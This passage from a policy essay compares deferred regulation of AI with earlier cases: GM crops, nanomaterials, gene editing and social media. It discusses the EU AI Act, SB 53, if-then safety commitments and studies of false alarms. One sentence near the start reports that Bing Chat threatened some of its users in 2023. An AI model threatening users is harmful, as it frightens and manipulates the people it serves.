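Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can readily catch a model that makes openly hostile statements about a group, but models trained not to do so still associate groups with different words and ideas. A review of safety benchmarks found that many of them mainly measured how capable a model was.

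A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during a launch in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect warnings. Finally, technology companies employ or fund much of the research community. Casper and colleagues say that five of the 17 people who signed the Bommasani article, among them a vice-president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had business ties not disclosed in the article.

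From this they conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to regulate, provided the rules produce information. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may build or release, from process rules, which make developers document, test and report. Their 15 proposals are mostly process rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all adopt more of these proposals.

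Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with similar calls from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and invite readers to guess which quotation came from which debate. The quotations are strikingly similar, but tobacco and fossil fuels proved dangerous, and the same words would have sounded just as evasive from someone defending a harmless product. When European governments demanded proof that GM crops had no adverse effects, scientific committees had already judged several of the products safe. Likewise, the business ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not show that it is wrong.

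The EU's trouble with standards supports those who want stronger evidence first. Legislators imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems before anyone knew how to measure compliance, and then had to postpone them. But those duties are more substantive than most of what Casper and colleagues propose, and reporting an incident doesn't require a finished standard.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group had called for a registry of models, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. In 2025, a larger group that included Narayanan argued in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article and proposes that the conference, the field's largest, organise such a consensus.

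California then tested the compromise. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who had all co-written the *Science* article, for advice on regulating frontier models. They reported in June 2025. That September, after a year's deferral, Newsom signed SB 53, a process rule that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CSIS finds similar signs of consensus on published safety frameworks elsewhere.

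### How fast to adopt a technology while learning about it

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors but may also prove dangerous, and that society learns over time whether it is. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains. In the earlier two-period example, waiting and learning was better if the chance of harm exceeded one in ten. If the technology doubles in power before the second period, the later benefit and the possible harm both double. Someone who waits and finds it safe still receives the doubled benefit, so of these two changes only the doubled harm affects the choice, and waiting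 becomes better whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in 20.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too fast if they do not pay for all the damage they cause. One rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because the same technology can do more damage in some sectors than in others. This supports the AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed.

Gans would object that regulators learn from real use, so restricting AI slows their learning. Both may be right about different risks. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it finds software flaws, but it cannot test how years of chatbot use affect pupils. That would justify strict checks for dangerous abilities before release, and a quicker release with close monitoring for effects on education or work.

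### Social media and GM crops as precedents

Earlier deferrals could have influenced AI policy through legislators' arguments, the advice available to them, or the design of laws. The influence on arguments is the best documented. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had an obligation to do better on AI.

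Such a statement shows that a senator drew the lesson, but if the lesson had changed the outcome, Congress should have passed a law. Three and a half years later it had passed no general law on frontier AI, so the precedent seems to have helped put AI on the agenda without settling what to do. It may also have drawn attention to the harms AI shares with social media, such as those to children, and away from AI's other harms.

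The British peer Holmes likened AI to steam power, and in the June 2026 debate another peer hoped AI would be less painful for working people than earlier innovations had been, but neither was comparing decisions to defer judgment. GM crops are a closer parallel to the AI Act, because in both cases the EU had to decide whether old categories fitted a new technique, but there is little sign that legislators drew on that parallel when they wrote the Act.

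### Advice lost and rebuilt

Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, which delivered a study of ChatGPT within two months of being asked. The US Congress had closed its own, and GAO only partly replaced it. The closure might seem to explain the lack of an American AI law.

The evidence for this is thin. The Bundestag's quick study mostly pointed to a law that the EU was already negotiating, and the French and British reports of 2017 and 2018 encouraged their parliaments to wait. The old American office called regulation of molecular machines premature, and might well have said the same about AI in 2018. Congress has also had plenty of bills, and no technical adviser could resolve the dispute over whether federal law should override state law.

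The lack of capacity matters more for enforcement. Some proposals would require the American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that one such proposal would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggests that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills still rely on independent organisations. The old assessment office wrote reports and never tested products, so its closure did not cause this shortage.

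### Laws made to be changed

Under the AI Act, the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list without a new law, and must consider every year whether the list needs changing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also change that threshold. The GM directive of 2001 had no comparable way to update its exemptions, and after the court ruled on gene editing in 2018, the EU took almost eight years to pass a new law.

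The speed of AI is enough to explain this contrast, so legislators need not have learned from gene editing. American supporters of flexible rules cite that speed. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verifiers, said of the FRONTIER Act that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

The AI Act's flexible design has already caused problems. Legislators left the technical content of the high-risk duties to standards bodies so that it could keep up with the technology, but the bodies missed their deadlines, which delayed the duties. Companies had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing exactly what they would have to do.

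Another design is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company agrees to add particular safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. A press release on the 2026 safety report, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, lists such commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures. They work like the protoassembler milestone that the American office suggested in 1991, but they improve on it by requiring someone to test whether the model has reached the threshold and by settling the response in advance.

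No one seems to have copied the idea from that report, which few people in AI are likely to have read. But the threshold has the same weakness as the old milestone, since a danger may arise in a way it does not measure. The same press release concedes that risk management still has few quantitative benchmarks. Companies that write their own thresholds also decide how much danger is acceptable, and a company close to a threshold has a commercial reason to move it. The SAFE AI Act would give that decision to the government by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models may gain abilities.

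## What ended each deferral and what it cost

The deferral on AI has ended in the EU but not in Britain or at the federal level in the United States. The other eight cases have all reached a verdict except molecular machines and heritable genome editing.

Germany has two rows in the table because it had two deferrals, and different events ended them. Its politicians put off a general law, while its inquiry commission proposed a halt on releases. The years run from the first deferral to the first binding rule or refusal.

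| Case | Who deferred | Stated reason | Condition for return | Research meanwhile | Years to a verdict | Trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: general law, 1981 | Research ministry | Guidelines already in place | No | Yes, with gaps | 9 | Court ruling | Hoechst's insulin plant held up |
| Germany: releasing microbes, 1987 | Inquiry commission | Effects hard to predict | Five-year limit | Yes, with gaps | Almost 3 | Objections from industry and researchers | None visible |
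| Molecular machines, 1991 | US Office of Technology Assessment | Rules premature | First protoassembler | Hardly any | None after 35 | None | Perhaps slower research |
| GM crops in Britain, 1998 | Ministers, by agreement with companies | Possible harm to wildlife | Trial results | Yes, £5.9 million | 5 | Trial results | Small benefits to farmers |
| GM crops in the EU, 1998 | Governments and the Commission | No labelling rules, safety unproven | Yes, but it kept changing | Not tied to the halt | 5½ | New rules and a trade complaint | Exports and farm income, amount disputed |
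| Nanomaterials, 2004 | British government, European Commission | Toxicity unknown | Progress reviews | Yes, far below advice | 15½ | No single event | Lost exposure data, possible harm to workers |
| Gene-edited crops, 2007 | European Commission | Complexity, no political agreement | No | Yes | 11 to a ruling, 19 to a law | Court ruling | Legal uncertainty |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | International summit committee | Safety, no societal consensus | Both resolved | Yes, mostly on safety | None after 11 | None | A few couples without a treatment |
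| Social media, 2019 | British and American health advisers | Weak evidence of cause | No | Yes, without company data | 7 in Britain | Scandals and campaigns | Harm of unknown size |
| AI, 2017–18 | French and British parliamentary bodies | Too early for a general law | No | Evidence reviews from 2023 | 6 to 7 in the EU, none yet in Britain | ChatGPT | Mass use before specific rules |

### What brought about the verdicts

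Court rulings in cases brought by campaigners ended two deferrals, Germany's on a general law and the EU's on gene-edited crops. Both courts chose the stricter reading of unclear law, so the technology then needed new legislation to go ahead. The Bundestag, which already had a draft, passed its Act far sooner than the EU, which started with a study.

Commercial pressure also helped defeat the German halt on releasing microbes, which industry opposed, and was one reason for the trade complaint against the EU's halt on GM crops.

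Scandals and public campaigns ended the deferral on social media, where reporters had a company's own documents and bereaved parents kept up the pressure for years. Other scandals had much less effect. He Jiankui's gene-edited babies did not lead any expert body to declare the technique acceptable or rule it out for good, and the "Magic-Nano" injuries in Germany did not involve nanoparticles.

Commissioned evidence ended only one deferral, on GM crops in Britain. Elsewhere it influenced the content of the verdict more than its timing. For example, the European Food Safety Authority's opinions helped set the criteria in the 2026 law on gene-edited plants, but the law came only after a court ruling.

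The launch of ChatGPT showed legislators what their draft barely covered, but it doesn't fit under any of these headings. No single event explains the rules on nanomaterials.

Campaigners contributed to three verdicts, more than any other group, and in two of them they acted through the courts. Only the British deferral on GM crops ended because its stated condition was met. The EU's halt came close, but most of the governments that had demanded labelling and tracing rules still opposed the next product after getting those rules.

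### Three explanations for the better outcomes

People have so far lost the least from the deferrals involving the British crop trials, molecular machines and heritable genome editing. They lost more with nanomaterials and social media, because they used the products while officials lacked answers. Companies went without a legal answer on gene-edited crops for more than a decade.

Funding for research may explain why some deferrals went better than others. This fits the British trials, where scientists chose enough fields to answer the question on which ministers had promised to base their decision. It also fits the failure on nanomaterials, where the government spent far less than its advisers had asked for. It doesn't fit social media, where British officials commissioned two reviews of the research and both were inconclusive. It also doesn't fit molecular machines, which had almost no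 research funding, because that deferral cost almost nothing.

Governments can also use a study as a reason to do nothing else. In Nanowerk's *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology* (2008), the Danish researcher Steffen Foss Hansen complained that many governments were asking for more information instead of acting. Britain avoided this with GM crops because the companies had agreed not to sell them during the trials.

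The second explanation for why deferrals ended is a fixed date or milestone. The British agreement on GM crops had an end date, and it worked. The European Commission also set itself dates for revising its definition of a nanomaterial and for its guidance on gene-edited plants, but missed them. The British date seems to have worked because companies would have been free to plant once the agreement lapsed, whereas the Commission lost nothing by being late. The American clause on embryo editing also lapses unless Congress renews it each year, though members can do so without reconsidering it.

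The American office's milestone for molecular machines had no such effect, because Congress had closed the office and nobody had the job of watching for it. In Britain, the Council for Science and Technology was still there in 2007 to carry out its two-year review of nanotechnology, and spending on safety research then rose. These cases support the third explanation, that a body was still in place to return to the question. Guston and Sarewitz argue that people can manage an unpredictable technology through small, correctable steps, but only if someone can monitor the results.

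But a body's survival did not ensure that a deferral ended promptly. The European Commission existed throughout the deferrals on nanomaterials and gene-edited crops, which took the longest to reach a binding rule. The French assessment office also survived, but it returned to AI only when the presidents of both chambers asked it to. The Council for Science and Technology had instructions to return to its question after a set time, which probably mattered more than its survival.

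None of the three explanations fits molecular machines or heritable editing, where waiting has done little harm because neither technology was ready to use. A body has much more room for error when it defers judgment on something nobody can yet sell or safely offer than when it is judging a product already in people's homes.

### Acting too soon

Regulators can also act against a danger that turns out not to exist, and critics of precaution say this happens often. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by collecting 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

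Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain how they judged the cases. Regulators had to have taken a mandatory measure, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence then had to give "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. For that evidence they looked first to reviews by international bodies, then to national reviews, and to journal articles only when there was neither. Their list divides as follows:

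| Judgment | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four real false alarms concerned diseases. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant extra maize because it expected blight to destroy much of the harvest, as in 1970. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve American soldiers, killing one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome.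 By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making and stockpiling the vaccine but deferring vaccination until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. In hindsight, that would have been the better choice. Others rejected it because they thought too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. Their objection was reasonable, since in 1957 an epidemic had arrived before doctors could give most of the doses.

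The other two false alarms were about saccharin and food irradiation. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't apply to humans. American regulators approved the irradiation of some foods in 1963, withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies, and approved nothing more until the early 1980s. The irradiation case is itself a long deferral, and the researchers themselves considered the technology safe for consumers.

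Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. They also argue that people soon notice over-regulation, so its effects may not last as long as those of a missed warning. The swine flu case fits this argument because officials knew their mistake within a winter, but the irradiation case fits it badly because that mistake lasted some fifteen years.

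Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to the criteria. Cox argued that the researchers called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proof of cause. Criteria this loose could count false alarms as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

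Their figures leave more doubt than that conclusion suggests. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, false alarms could rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The undecided cases include GM organisms and the suspected danger of GM maize to monarch butterflies.

The list also came mostly from a few writers who thought regulators overreacted. It is therefore useful for estimating how often accusations of overreaction hold up, but it can't show how often precautionary measures are unnecessary. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of the measures themselves.

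The definition also misses many deferrals. Hansen and Tickner note that the unofficial American halt on new nuclear plants could be discounted because no regulator had ordered it. The same reasoning would exclude the EU's halt on GM crops, even if the crops prove safe.

### Limits of the nine cases

All nine cases became well known, mostly because people fought over them. Deferring judgment on a technology that then failed or proved harmless would have left little trace. Suppose experts deferred judgment on 100 technologies and ten of those deferrals did serious harm. If people remembered all ten but only nine of the other 90, more than half of the remembered deferrals would be harmful ones, although the true share was a tenth.

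The European Environment Agency had a similar problem with the fourteen cases in its first volume on early warnings. The editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable, so every case involved a warning that governments had failed to heed. The agency acknowledged the gap and added a chapter on false alarms to the second volume.

Nine cases are also too few to separate the causes. Only the British crop trials combined a well-funded study, an enforceable date and a body ready to receive the results, so no one can tell which of these mattered most. The cases are not independent either. The EU's halt on GM crops shaped the 2001 directive, which caused the trouble over gene editing, and the European Commission was involved in four of the nine.

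The cost estimates are the weakest part of the comparison, because each depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* suggests that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while those of failing to act are spread out and harder to see. That fits nanomaterials and social media. But the costs of halting a technology can be just as hard to see. For example, estimates of the income European farmers lost by not growing GM crops are disputed.

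People also sometimes disagree about what counts as a cost. For gene-edited crops, Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that the studies needed for GM approval in the EU often add tens of millions of euros to a crop's development, which in practice keeps small breeders out. They also count only about ten edited varieties approved for sale in five other countries, so European farmers have missed few products. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified*, a commentary on the 2018 judgment, defends the strict rules as sound precaution. On that view, some of what breeders lost was necessary for protection.

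Economists can measure the cost of a delay more directly when it affects a market price. Walter (2026), in *Regulatory Delay, Uncertainty, and the Cost of Foreign Investment Screening*, studied foreign takeovers of Australian companies, which need government approval. When approval came, the target company's shares rose by 2.9% more than otherwise expected. That rise was worth about a fifth of what its shareholders stood to gain from the deal, and it shows how much the uncertainty had lowered the price. Researchers could try the same method on seed or technology companies on the day of a verdict. They would probably find little effect for the sweet corn whose approval ended the EU's halt, since Syngenta said the approval made no financial difference. Share prices also reflect only what investors lost by waiting, not the harm that the delay prevented.
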